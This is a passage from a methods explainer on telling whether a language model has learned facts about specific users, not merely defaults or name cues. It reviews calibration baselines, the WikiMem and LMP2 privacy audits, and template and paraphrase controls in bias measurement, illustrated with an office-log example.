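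*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence that exposure alone can shift a model's preference. The study invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts, and trained existing models on one of these facts more often for one person and on another more often for the other. As the imbalance grew, the models increasingly favoured the person who had appeared more often in training with the fact in the prompt, although the fact was true of both. The measured preference rose from 0.028 to 0.232 in a Qwen model, from 0.002 to 0.064 in a Llama model and from 0.013 to 0.564 in a Ministral model.

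For an unfamiliar user, a model may fall back on the average of the unfamiliar users in its training data rather than the average of everyone. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to half B and half C. If most people with few lines in the office log are trainees who start in the chat program, a model trained on the log may predict "chat" for Bogdan because he too is unfamiliar.

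A single invented name also does not reliably show the fallback. As soon as Zucchet and colleagues' models began to learn about individuals, they made overconfident wrong predictions about people they had never seen. This is another reason to average over several invented names, since confident guesses in different directions partly cancel.

### Making users comparable

If the engineer can't retrain the model, she can invent names that have as many tokens as Bogdan's and are about as common, and do the same for Anna. Comparing each user with their own matched names is then fairer than comparing Anna with Bogdan. The NameTrace results give some support for this kind of correction. Nayeem and Rafiei subtracted the average gap in one half of their pairs from the gaps in the other half, which removed between 73% and 97% of the middle-layer gap, depending on the task. The correction worked much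 worse when they used the average from a different task or a different level of evidence, so the engineer has to estimate it with the same model and template.

Matching on frequency requires an estimate of how often the name appeared in training. If the training data is public, a search tool can count the appearances. *MemoReason* (2026) used Infini-gram to do this for OLMo 3. For other models, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses a word-frequency score based on web pages, Wikipedia and news. Neither the count nor the score measures how much the model learned about a name. In *MemoReason*, the average frequency of the names in a document did not clearly predict how much accuracy fell when fictitious names replaced them (the correlation was −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero).

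The effect of frequency may also be nonlinear. In tests of question answering in Arabic and English, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found the best performance for names and other terms that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in the training data, and worse performance for rarer and more common ones. Comparing names of similar frequency is therefore safer than fitting one straight line to all names. Even a close match doesn't control for the name's associations with a language, a gender or a famous person. It also doesn't correct for the difference between Anna's 6,000 lines and Bogdan's 40, because the invented names have no lines.

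If the engineer can retrain the model, she can replace every name in the log with a random identifier of, say, five tokens. This equalises token count and removes most of what pretraining taught the model about the names. Identifiers can still share tokens, as random numbers often do. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied ID numbers for products and businesses in *How to Index Item IDs for Recommendation Foundation Models*. Unrelated items such as "4332" and "4389" can share the token "43", which they avoided by giving each item its own new token. On Amazon beauty products, this put the correct item among the top five suggestions 3.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for random numbers, but on Yelp there was hardly any difference.

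Giving each user a new token would remove the overlap in the office too, but each token's vector would start at random, and Bogdan's would be trained on only 40 lines. Users would still have unequal amounts of data with either kind of identifier. The result also applies only to the identifiers, not to the names that the office software may put in the prompt.

Without retraining the model, the engineer can calculate $w$ for each colleague from the log and the model's output, and plot it against that person's number of training lines. If $w$ is near 0 for people with 40 lines and near 1 for people with several thousand, the plot shows roughly how much data the model needs before its probabilities reflect an individual's behaviour. For anyone with fewer lines than that, a probability close to the office average is weak evidence of what the person does.

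In this plot, $w$ is unstable for people whose own share is close to the average, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. It is also uncertain for people with few lines. For example, ten deploys in 40 lines are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 40%. If the engineer instead plots only the size of each user's difference from the average, she can't separate exposure from behaviour. People with thousands of lines have been in the office for years, and they may deploy more often because they are senior.

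Training on equal amounts of data per user tests the effect of line counts directly. The engineer could keep a random 40 of Anna's lines, retrain the model and run the probe again. If the gap nearly disappears, the difference in line counts caused most of it. The engineer would need to repeat the training with several samples, because 40 lines from someone who deploys 24% of the time will usually contain anywhere from 4 to 15 deploys.

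This discards more than 99% of Anna's data, and the model may learn little about either person. In *Aplaud* (2026), a study of models with separate parameters for each user, keeping only 10% of each user's data lowered accuracy from 0.68 to 0.63 on one dataset and from 0.79 to 0.69 on another. The personalised model then did worse on both datasets than one without personalisation. The engineer could instead repeat Bogdan's 40 lines 150 times, but that adds no information about him, and the model may memorise chance details from his first four weeks.

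Models also may not learn equally about each user from equal amounts of data, because the users' names differ in how they appeared in pretraining. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), the frequency of a name or term in pretraining was the strongest predictor of whether models learned new facts about it in further training, and they never learned some of the rare ones. When An and Rudinger fine-tuned their model on data in which names were spread evenly over demographic groups and token counts, it still treated the groups differently. Giving everyone the same number of lines can also change the model's default predictions, because it changes how common each action is in the training data. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023), a model fine-tuned on balanced answers gave rare answers about six times as often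 as before.

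## When the answer is common for everyone

In the 14:00 lists, "email" has the highest probability for Anna, 0.52. Suppose the engineer puts the generic subject "this person" in the user field and gets 0.60 for "email" and 0.03 for "deploy". "Email" comes first even without a name in the prompt, so the engineer can't learn anything about Anna from its first place on her list. Her name lowers its probability slightly. "Deploy" is second on her list, but it is eight times as probable for her as for the generic subject.

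### Answers that a model favours for any user

A default answer can come from the log or from pretraining. If most of the office opens email after lunch, a high probability of "email" for an unknown person is a good forecast. But models also assign extra probability to words that were common in their pretraining data, even where those words are poor answers. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, on sorting texts into 14 equally common categories. GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often it chose a category correlated at 0.67 with how often the category's name appeared on the web.

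Tests of factual knowledge have the same problem. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) gives the example of a model that assigns a higher probability to "French" than to "English" as someone's native language when the prompt doesn't name the person. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) removed the names from prompts such as "Dante was born in ___". For most types of fact, the predictions without a name correlated strongly with the predictions for named people. Including the name changed the predictions only moderately, which the paper calls "guided guessing".

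A correct guess of this kind is hard to distinguish from knowledge. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) disrupted the models' processing of the subject and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. The probability tended to fall less for answers that the prompt's wording already favoured (correlation −0.41), and sometimes it rose.

### Dividing by the default

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration, where "calibration" means removing a bias rather than matching confidence to accuracy. One of their prompts contained two film reviews, one labelled "Negative" and one "Positive", followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. "N/A" contains no opinion, so an unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The method divides each label's probability on a real review by its probability on "N/A" and picks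 the label with the larger result. If a real review gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative", dividing gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative".

For questions about people, the researchers replaced the name with the neutral text, as in "N/A was born in". This is the same idea as putting a generic subject in the user field. On the LAMA facts, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 23.5% to 30.1% when the prompt contained no solved examples. With four examples, accuracy was about 62% with or without it.

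### When synonyms share the probability

The top answer can also mislead because a model divides probability among different ways of saying the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, so "puddle" can get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath". In another example, about the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but ranks "Canada" first if the other option is "U.S. of A.".

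Their remedy also compares each answer with a default. It scores an answer $y$ by

$$\ln P(y \mid x) - \ln P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})$$

where $x$ is the full question and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:". An unusual wording has a low probability in both terms, so its rarity largely cancels. With the largest GPT-3, the score raised accuracy on the science test OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%. On another science test, ARC Easy, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

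Splitting probability among several answers can greatly change a measurement. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports on models trained on text containing correct answers and systematic errors. When the errors followed two rules instead of one, the models gave the correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one in 79% of pairs, up from 47%. But the correct answers' share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The apparent preference for truth arose because the wrong answers divided the same probability between them. The paper no longer uses the experiment as evidence for its original argument.

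In an office log, people might write "chat", "Slack" and "Teams" for the same activity. If the model gives each of these a probability of 0.20 and "email" 0.40, email ranks first even though messaging has 0.60 in total. Comparing the probability of one answer between two users is safer, because the synonyms don't change the ratio between the users' probabilities if the model divides probability among them in the same proportions for both users.

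Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that unlisted synonyms can't change the top answer if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the first two. Anna's five tokens leave 0.03 of the probability, and "email" leads "deploy" by 0.28, so "email" would stay first even if the whole remainder belonged to synonyms of "deploy".

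They also found that the score from Holtzman and colleagues penalises an answer that fits many questions, even when that answer is right. The score helped when the prompt didn't list the possible answers, but it generally lowered accuracy for models that did better with the list. The office probe doesn't list the possible actions, and it is meant to find what is particular to a user, so the engineer partly wants a penalty on popular answers. But she shouldn't treat the result as a better forecast of what Anna will do.

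### How WikiMem tests for facts about a person

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) applies this kind of correction to individual people. EU law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, but if the data is in a language model, someone first has to find out which facts the model has learned. Staufer's dataset, WikiMem, covers 243 types of fact from the public database Wikidata, including occupation, spouse and blood type.

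For each fact, the test fills a sentence such as "Jane's profession is ___" with the true value and with 100 values of the same type that belong to other people, such as "nurse" or "carpenter". Using the same type matters, because almost any profession would be more probable there than an arbitrary word. The test then computes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each complete sentence,

$$\text{NLL}(h, v) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

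where $h$ is the person, $v$ the value, $w_1, \dots, w_T$ the sentence's tokens and $w_{<t}$ the tokens before $w_t$. A lower NLL means a more probable sentence. The score of a value is

$$s(h, v) = \big[\text{NLL}(h_0, v) - \text{NLL}(h, v)\big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{h} \in S(h)}\big[\text{NLL}(h_0, v) - \text{NLL}(\tilde{h}, v)\big]$$

Here $h_0$ is a generic subject such as "this person", $S(h)$ is a set of names that look like the person's, $\tilde{h}$ is one of those names, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the adjustment. The first bracket measures how much more probable the value becomes when the person's name replaces the generic subject. The second measures the same increase for the similar-looking names, and subtracting it removes the effect of how the name looks.

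Staufer sets $\alpha$ to 1, which has a consequence that is easy to miss. Rearranging the formula gives

$$s(h, v) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{NLL}(h_0, v) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{h}}\big[\text{NLL}(\tilde{h}, v)\big] - \text{NLL}(h, v)$$

The score compares the person only with the generic subject when $\alpha = 0$, and only with the similar names when $\alpha = 1$. Raising the weight therefore shifts the comparison from one baseline to the other rather than adding a second correction to the first.

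The NLL also includes the tokens of the name. If the name comes before the value, these tokens add the same amount to every value's NLL, so they don't affect the ranking for one person. But a rare name raises the NLL of every value, which makes raw scores for two people hard to compare. The engineer avoids this by counting only the tokens of the answer.

WikiMem counts a fact as learned if the highest-scoring candidate is a true value. It repeats the test with 11 phrasings, a basic sentence and ten paraphrases. With one true value and 100 different alternatives, random scores would put the true value first about 1% of the time. If one success in 11 independent tries were enough, random scores would make a fact count as learned about 10% of the time. The number of phrasings that must succeed therefore matters, but Staufer's description of the main results leaves it unclear. Staufer describes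 them as the percentage of phrasings that put a true value first, but also says that a single failure means the fact doesn't count.

A second measure, strength, uses each candidate value's lead, which is its margin over the best other candidate. The lead is negative for most candidates, because another value beats them. Strength is the true value's lead minus the average lead across all candidates, divided by the standard deviation of those leads.

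### What WikiMem found

Staufer tested 15 models with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters on 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people. The facts were occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. Every model had learned more about the well-known people:

| Model | Well-known people | Lesser-known people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 22.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 13.5% |
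| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 6.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B passed for over 80% of the facts about well-known people under the lenient rule, which requires only one successful phrasing. Extra chances to succeed by luck explain some of the difference between 38.8% and 80%, but luck alone would produce only about 10%. The model must therefore have produced much of what it had learned under some phrasings and not others.

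Larger models didn't reliably score higher. For lesser-known people, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 18.7%, lower than the 8-billion-parameter version. But strength increased with size, from 2.73 in the smallest model to 3.77 in the largest Llama. Larger models may therefore hold fewer associations of this kind but separate them more clearly from the alternatives. Adding other true facts about the person to the prompt lowered the rates in all models.

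The alternatives also vary in difficulty. Staufer mentions a model that prefers "mathematician" when Wikidata has "logician", which the test would count as a failure. The test could also credit a model with knowledge it lacks, if the alternatives happen to fit the sentence badly.

### Calibrated scores for the office log

With $\alpha = 0$, the score of an answer is the logarithm of its probability for the user divided by its probability for the generic subject. The 14:00 lists give these scores:

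| Answer | Generic subject | Anna | Anna's score | Bogdan | Bogdan's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| email | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.14 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| deploy | 0.03 | 0.24 | 2.08 | ≤ 0.03 | ≤ 0 |

The order of Anna's two answers reverses. Bogdan's scores are near or below zero, so the model's predictions for him on these two actions are roughly the same as for an unnamed person.

Suppose the engineer tries "Anne", a similar name that doesn't occur in the log, and "deploy" has a probability of 0.05. Part of the increase over the generic subject comes from having a name like Anna's in the field. That part is $\ln(0.05/0.03) = 0.51$, and with $\alpha = 1$ Anna's score for "deploy" falls from 2.08 to 1.57. The shortcut gives the same result, $\ln(0.24/0.05) = 1.57$, which means "deploy" is still almost five times as probable for Anna as for Anne.

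The adjustment may remove too much. Training on Anna's lines changes weights that also process "Anne", so the model can partly apply Anna's habit to the similar name. If that is why Anne's probability is 0.05 and not 0.03, subtracting it removes some of what the model learned from Anna. Comparison with a reference model can help distinguish this effect from an answer that is common for everyone.

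Like other ratios, these scores understate common habits. If the model gives "email" 0.95 for a colleague who nearly always opens her email first, her score is only $\ln(0.95/0.60) = 0.46$, less than a quarter of Anna's score for "deploy". In log-odds, the colleague's habit is 2.54 above the generic subject and Anna's is 2.32, so the two are about equally distinctive.

A very rare answer can rank too high. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 scores 2.30, more than "deploy", so the engineer should decide in advance how probable an answer must be to enter the ranking.

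### The LMP2 audit of names

Commercial chat services don't usually let outsiders score a sentence of their choice, so WikiMem's method doesn't work on them directly. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapts it into a tool called LMP2. The tool sends the model a sentence that ends in a fragment of two letters or digits, such as "Anna's eye colour is bl", and tells it to return the corrected word. It tests each of 50 personal attributes with up to five phrasings. The fragments are the first two characters of the true value and 20 random pairs of characters. Values that the model returns often and with high probability rank highest.

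The researchers ran eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented ones. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 2.0 returned the 20 most probable tokens with their logprobs. GPT-5, Grok-3 and Command A returned only text, so the researchers counted each reply as one vote and ignored it if the generic subject had produced the same reply. On a text-only service, this method would correctly discard Anna's "email", but it would also miss "deploy" because that word never comes first for her.

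The tool's confidence score measures how strongly the replies concentrate on one value. It was generally higher for famous people than for invented ones, though the gap was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. Several models gave wrong values with high confidence. For accounts on websites, the average confidence was about 0.57, but only about 2% of the values were correct. Many models gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that such defaults were most evident for invented names.

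LMP2 subtracts the score an answer gets for a generic subject, which should have removed answers that are common for everyone. It didn't, possibly because the model's default answer after a name differs from its default after "this person". A model could answer "right-handed" for an unnamed person and "ambidextrous" after any name, and the subtraction would then make "ambidextrous" look like something it had learned about the named person. Testing invented names would reveal this, because the model would answer "ambidextrous" for all of them.

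### What GPT-4o got right about ordinary people

In the second part of the study, 303 residents of the EU entered their own names, chose three attributes each and judged GPT-4o's answers. They rated 45% of its top answers correct. For 11 of the 50 attributes, the figure was 60% or more:

| Attribute | Correct | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | 105 |
| Number of people killed | 88% | 8 |
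| Sexual orientation | 84% | 61 |
| Native language | 77% | 56 |
| Eye colour | 72% | 54 |
| Hair colour | 72% | 43 |
| Facial hair | 71% | 14 |
| Awards received | 67% | 3 |
| Languages spoken | 63% | 30 |
| Country of citizenship | 62% | 28 |
| Place of education | 60% | 10 |

Most of these attributes have few possible values, or one value that is much more common than the others. The number of people killed is the clearest example, because the answer is zero for nearly everyone. Three of the 11 figures are based on ten people or fewer. GPT-4o did badly on attributes that have many possible values and are hard to guess from a name. It got 7% of occupations, 4% of birth dates and none of the 47 heights right.

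Staufer and Morehouse point out that accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes. Always answering "brown" would be wrong for everyone with blue eyes, so the model must have used some other information. It could have used the name, since blue eyes are more common in some countries than in others. The test may also have helped, because one in 21 fragments came from the participant's own answer, and "bl" makes "blue" more likely for anybody. Subtracting the generic subject's result for the same fragment should remove some of this help, but perhaps not all.

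GPT-4o's answers were correct 61% of the time for attributes that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32% for the rest. This gap is weak evidence that GPT-4o had learned about these people from the web, because the two groups contain different attributes. Sex or gender, for example, was usually online and is easy to guess from a name. Occupation is a better test, because it was online for 25 of the 30 people who chose it and is hard to guess from a first name. GPT-4o got two of the 30 right.

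The results for famous people are harder to explain as guesses. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave correct birth dates at least 83% of the time. The researchers put the chance of guessing a full date at less than 1 in 35,000. The two-digit fragment reveals the day, but 12 months and a hundred possible years still leave about 1,200 dates.

### Guessing from a name and knowing the person

A model can answer correctly because it has learned something about people with a certain kind of name. When *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* gave a model the name Giuseppe Angeli and asked about his citizenship, it answered "Italy", which a stranger might have guessed from the name. The LMP2 study found the same effect. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background rated 50.3% of answers as correct, compared with 28.4% for those who thought it didn't.

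Subtracting a generic subject doesn't remove such guesses, because "this person" doesn't suggest a nationality. Suppose the office model gives "translate" a probability of 0.005 for the generic subject and 0.02 for Bogdan. His score is 1.39, which could reflect a habit. If invented colleagues called Miroslav and Zoran also get 0.02, though, his score against them is zero, and the increase probably comes from the kind of name he has.

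This works only if the similar names keep the cue. Staufer's examples for "Jane Doe" are "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod". "Enaj" has the same letters as "Jane" but isn't a familiar woman's name, so the value "female" could keep part of its high score for Jane even if the model has learned nothing about her. Real names with the same associations are a better control than scrambled ones.

People who don't fit the pattern provide a better test. If a Giuseppe Angeli is Swiss and the model answers "Switzerland", the name can't easily explain the answer. In the office, the engineer could look for colleagues whose logged habits differ from those of others in the same department or with similar names. A model that predicts only from cues will wrongly predict that these people fit the pattern.

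Nobody can tell from a single correct output how the model produced it. Staufer and colleagues list four possibilities: the model memorised a record, inferred the answer from context, combined indirect clues from its training data or fell back on what is common in the population. The distinction may not matter much to the person concerned. Staufer and Morehouse argue that a model which repeatedly attaches a claim to someone's name can harm that person wherever the claim came from. It matters to the engineer because she wants to know whether training on Anna's log taught the model about Anna.

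### Is the generic subject neutral?

The choice of neutral input can make a large difference. When Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 on a film-review task, its accuracy was 66.5% without calibration. Using "the" as the neutral input raised it to 69.1%, and using "the man." raised it to 79.4%. *Batch Calibration* (2023) shows how "N/A" can add a bias of its own. If a task asks whether a sentence answers a question and both are "N/A", the model leans towards yes because the two texts are identical. "This person" has a similar weakness in the office log. Every training line has a name in that position, so the model's output for "User: this person." may reflect its pretraining rather than the office average.

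*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that, for a choice between two labels, five calibration methods all compare the log-odds of an answer with a baseline and differ only in the baseline they use, such as an empty input, random words or the average over all the test items. For a user probe, the corresponding baselines are a generic subject, invented names and the average colleague. In nine of the study's test conditions, the log-odds contained no information about the question, and in eight of those no method repaired the results. Similarly, if Bogdan's name doesn't change the model's predictions, comparing them with a baseline won't show what the model has learned about him.

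The choice of baseline affects some comparisons and not others. If "deploy" had 0.02 for the generic subject, Anna's score would be 2.48, and if it had 0.05, her score would be 1.57. Either would still put "deploy" far ahead of "email". The difference between Anna's and Bogdan's scores for "deploy" doesn't depend on the generic subject at all, because both scores subtract the same number:

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_0} - \ln\frac{p_B}{p_0} = \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

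where $p_0$ is the probability for the generic subject. The engineer therefore needs a generic subject to find out which answers are distinctive for one user, but not to compare one answer between two users. This no longer holds once she adjusts for similar names, since Anna and Bogdan then have separate baselines.

When she does need a generic subject, she can try several, such as "this person", "someone" and "an employee", and report the range of scores. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) similarly averaged over many random texts made of words from the task's own data. The baseline also has to come from the same template as the user's result. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a model's default varies from one query to the next, so a fixed correction misses part of it. For example, if the default is "email" at 09:00 and "meeting"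 at 16:00, a generic score from the morning would make every user's afternoon look distinctive.

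## When the wording of the prompt drives the result

The wording of the prompt affects a model's default answer, and it can also change the difference between two users. With the template "User: {name}. Time: 14:00. First action:", "email" has a probability of 0.52 for Anna and 0.61 for Bogdan. Suppose the engineer tries "At 14:00, {name} starts with" and gets 0.58 for Anna and 0.53 for Bogdan. Repeating the requests would confirm both results, so the reversal is not noise. If the engineer used only one template, their conclusion about which user the model links more closely with email would depend on which template they chose.

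### Templates that create, hide or reverse a difference

Researchers who study social bias met this problem early, because many of their tests put words for different groups into the same short sentence. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded such sentences by hand and measured the bias again in RoBERTa, a small model by present standards. For example, they changed the sentiment template "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]" to "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTIONAL STATE] due to the situation". They checked whether the model gave male or female versions a higher probability of being positive. Of 40 rewordings, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original. Nine removed a significant difference, three created one and one reversed it.

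Wording had an even larger effect in a fill-in-the-blank test of which personality traits the model links with men and which with women:

| Template | Positive traits linked more closely with men |
|---|---|
| [TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]. | 21.7% |
| [TARGET] was [ATTRIBUTE]. | 66.5% |
| [TARGET] can be described as [ATTRIBUTE]. | 6.1% |

Correcting for a model's default answer doesn't protect against wording effects, since the score behind these figures already corrects for how readily the model predicts each gender without the trait. The templates differ slightly in meaning because "was" can suggest that something is no longer true, but that doesn't seem enough to triple the share of good qualities linked with men.

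A template can also sound natural with some values filled in and odd with others. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) put racial groups into sentences such as "It was a splendid show of {race} heritage" and had models classify the sentiment. Many models misclassified positive and neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences mentioned White people than when they mentioned most other groups. The researchers doubt that this is real prejudice. English texts often state a person's race when the person isn't White and leave it out otherwise, a pattern that linguists call markedness. Phrases such as "a White cartoonist" are therefore unusual, and models may make more mistakes on them.

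This explanation is a hypothesis, because Kohankhaki and colleagues didn't train models on text with different habits of mentioning race. Sentences about African Americans produced a similar pattern, which might come from prejudice, and the test can't distinguish the two causes. The office log could create the same problem. If it adds a surname only for colleagues who share a first name, a template with full names matches how the log refers to them but not how it refers to Anna. Part of the measured difference between her and them would then come from the name format.

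More recent audits use many paraphrases instead of one template, but averaging over them can hide opposite effects. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes, with five kinds of rewording. Llama 3 8B's accuracy changed by only 0.12% on average, but it rose by 1.9% with more formal text and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. Switching between active and passive sentences lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 7.3% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation.

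Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording is random variation between runs. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), a model's choice changed at least once across three equivalent wordings for 10.5% of the items, but it also changed across three identical requests for 6.3%. The models' bias scores still varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across five templates, though the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

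Other findings change little when the prompt is reworded. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had two commercial models rate 500 places on qualities such as intelligence and morality, then reworded the prompts. One model, Jev-1.14, gave lower intelligence ratings to places with high infant mortality. When the prompt identified places by their coordinates, the correlation stayed between −0.72 and −0.76 in every version. The engineer can't know in advance whether her own result is this stable, so she needs to measure how much the wording affects it.

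### Why changing one word is a compound treatment

The effect of losing ten kilograms on a patient's health depends on whether the patient dieted, exercised or had surgery, because each of these also affects health in other ways. In causal inference, an intervention that bundles several changes in this way is called a compound treatment.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment. Replacing "male" with "female" in a patient's description changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the tokens, how common they are and how they fit with the surrounding words. Pronouns or a name could signal the same gender, and each version could have a different effect, so "the effect of gender" doesn't specify a single comparison. Replacing "Anna" with "Bogdan" has the same problem, even though the edit itself is clear.

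Their opening experiment used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam, in which gender was not medically relevant. Swapping all the gendered words changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 14.9% of cases (about 137 questions). Paraphrasing one randomly chosen sentence, with the gender left alone, changed the answer in 14.1% of cases (about 130). Chance could easily produce a difference this small (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% figure alone does not show that the model diagnoses men and women differently.

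A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was less sensitive to both edits, but its answers changed more often after the gender swap (7.4% of cases) than after the other edit (6.0%, p = 0.04). The larger model therefore seems to react somewhat to gender itself, though much less than the 7.4% alone would suggest.

### Matching the paraphrases and testing the difference

A paraphrase baseline is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the edit of interest. When Yang and colleagues had paraphrases change 60% of the tokens instead of 5%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. The effect of an edit would therefore look too small if the paraphrase changed much more text than the edit did, and too large if it changed much less.

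They therefore matched each paraphrase to its edit by the amount of text changed. They measured this by counting the tokens that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original prompt into the edited one, then dividing by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts, with feedback on its results, to write a paraphrase with the same share of changes, to within 0.5 percentage points. If it never succeeded, they used the closest attempt that didn't change too much. In one example, the gender swap changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense".

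Each original prompt $x_i$ now has two edited versions, and the test compares how far each one moves the model's answer probabilities:

$$\Delta_i = d(x_i, x_i^{\text{swap}}) - d(x_i, x_i^{\text{para}})$$

Here $d$ is the JSD or KL divergence between the model's answers to the two prompts. If gender matters no more than rewording, the average of $\Delta_i$ over all the prompts should be zero or less. A one-sided paired t-test checks this by dividing the average by its standard error. Pairing helps because the model's answers to some prompts change with any edit, and subtracting removes much of the change that the two edits share.

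To apply this to users, suppose the 14:00 prompt has 14 tokens. Changing " Anna" to " Bog" and "dan" replaces one token and inserts another, which is two edits, or 14%. A matching paraphrase could replace "Time" with "Hour" and "action" with "task". If the two users' distributions differ by 0.078 bits and the paraphrase changes Anna's distribution by 0.030 bits, $\Delta$ is 0.048 bits. The engineer would repeat this for other times of day and test the average $\Delta$.

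Matching the number of tokens doesn't ensure that they are equally important. "Action" comes just before the answer and indicates what kind of word should follow, so replacing it could change the result much more than replacing a word near the start. A short log line also allows few paraphrases, which is a reason to use several and examine the effect of each.

### What passed the test in medical prompts

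Yang and colleagues reanalysed MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models' medical decisions more than those of human experts. For each of 100 patient descriptions, the model must judge whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should see a doctor, and whether they need resources such as lab tests. The descriptions are then edited to swap or remove the patient's gender, add uncertain phrases such as "I think", or add expressive language such as exclamations.

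Four edits, three questions, five measures and two Llama 3.1 models gave 120 tests against the matched paraphrases. Only five were significant after a Bonferroni correction within each group of 12. All five involved expressive language and the 8-billion-parameter model. Neither swapping nor removing gender had a detectable effect beyond that of rewording.

Even those five results need some caution. The expressive and uncertain versions changed so much text that GPT-5.2 often couldn't write a paraphrase that changed as much, and every paraphrase that missed its target changed too little. Comparing an edit with a smaller paraphrase makes the edit look more influential than it is. Most of the shortfalls for expressive language were small, so the researchers doubt that they explain the result.

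The results differed with an unmatched baseline. When the researchers added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" instead of paraphrasing, both kinds of style edit produced many significant results. The style edits change far more tokens than one added sentence does.

A comparison with sampling noise alone would also have been misleading. The researchers drew ten answers to every prompt and found that answers to the edited and original prompts differed by more than sampling noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, no measure showed an effect beyond that of paraphrasing. The two analyses use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop. Still, a small p-value from a test against repeated requests doesn't rule out wording effects.

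A test that finds so little might be unable to detect any effect, so Yang and colleagues ran two controls. As a positive control, they swapped the gender words again and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, and all five measures detected the effect. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. For the smaller model, four of the five measures detected no significant effect, and KL divergence gave a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. In simulations with no true effect, the tests gave false positives 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

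### A real shift that rarely changes the answer

Comparing only the model's final answers discards most of the information in the probabilities. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, JSD and KL divergence measure the change, but the rate of changed answers stays the same because "yes" is still the most probable answer.

Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters by adding random shifts of known size to the models' real log-odds. JSD and KL divergence reliably detected moderate shifts, but the rate of changed answers and two other measures based on final answers often did little better than chance. The problem was worst for the question about resources, where the smaller model originally answered "yes" for 99 of 100 patients. Few shifts are large enough to change such one-sided answers. In the office, "email" comes first for both Anna and Bogdan, so a comparison of top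 answers would also miss any shift that leaves "email" first.

JSD has no sign, so it doesn't show the direction of a change. If an edit raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.62 for one prompt and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.38 for another, the JSD is the same in both cases. Testing whether an edit pushes answers in one direction requires a signed measure.

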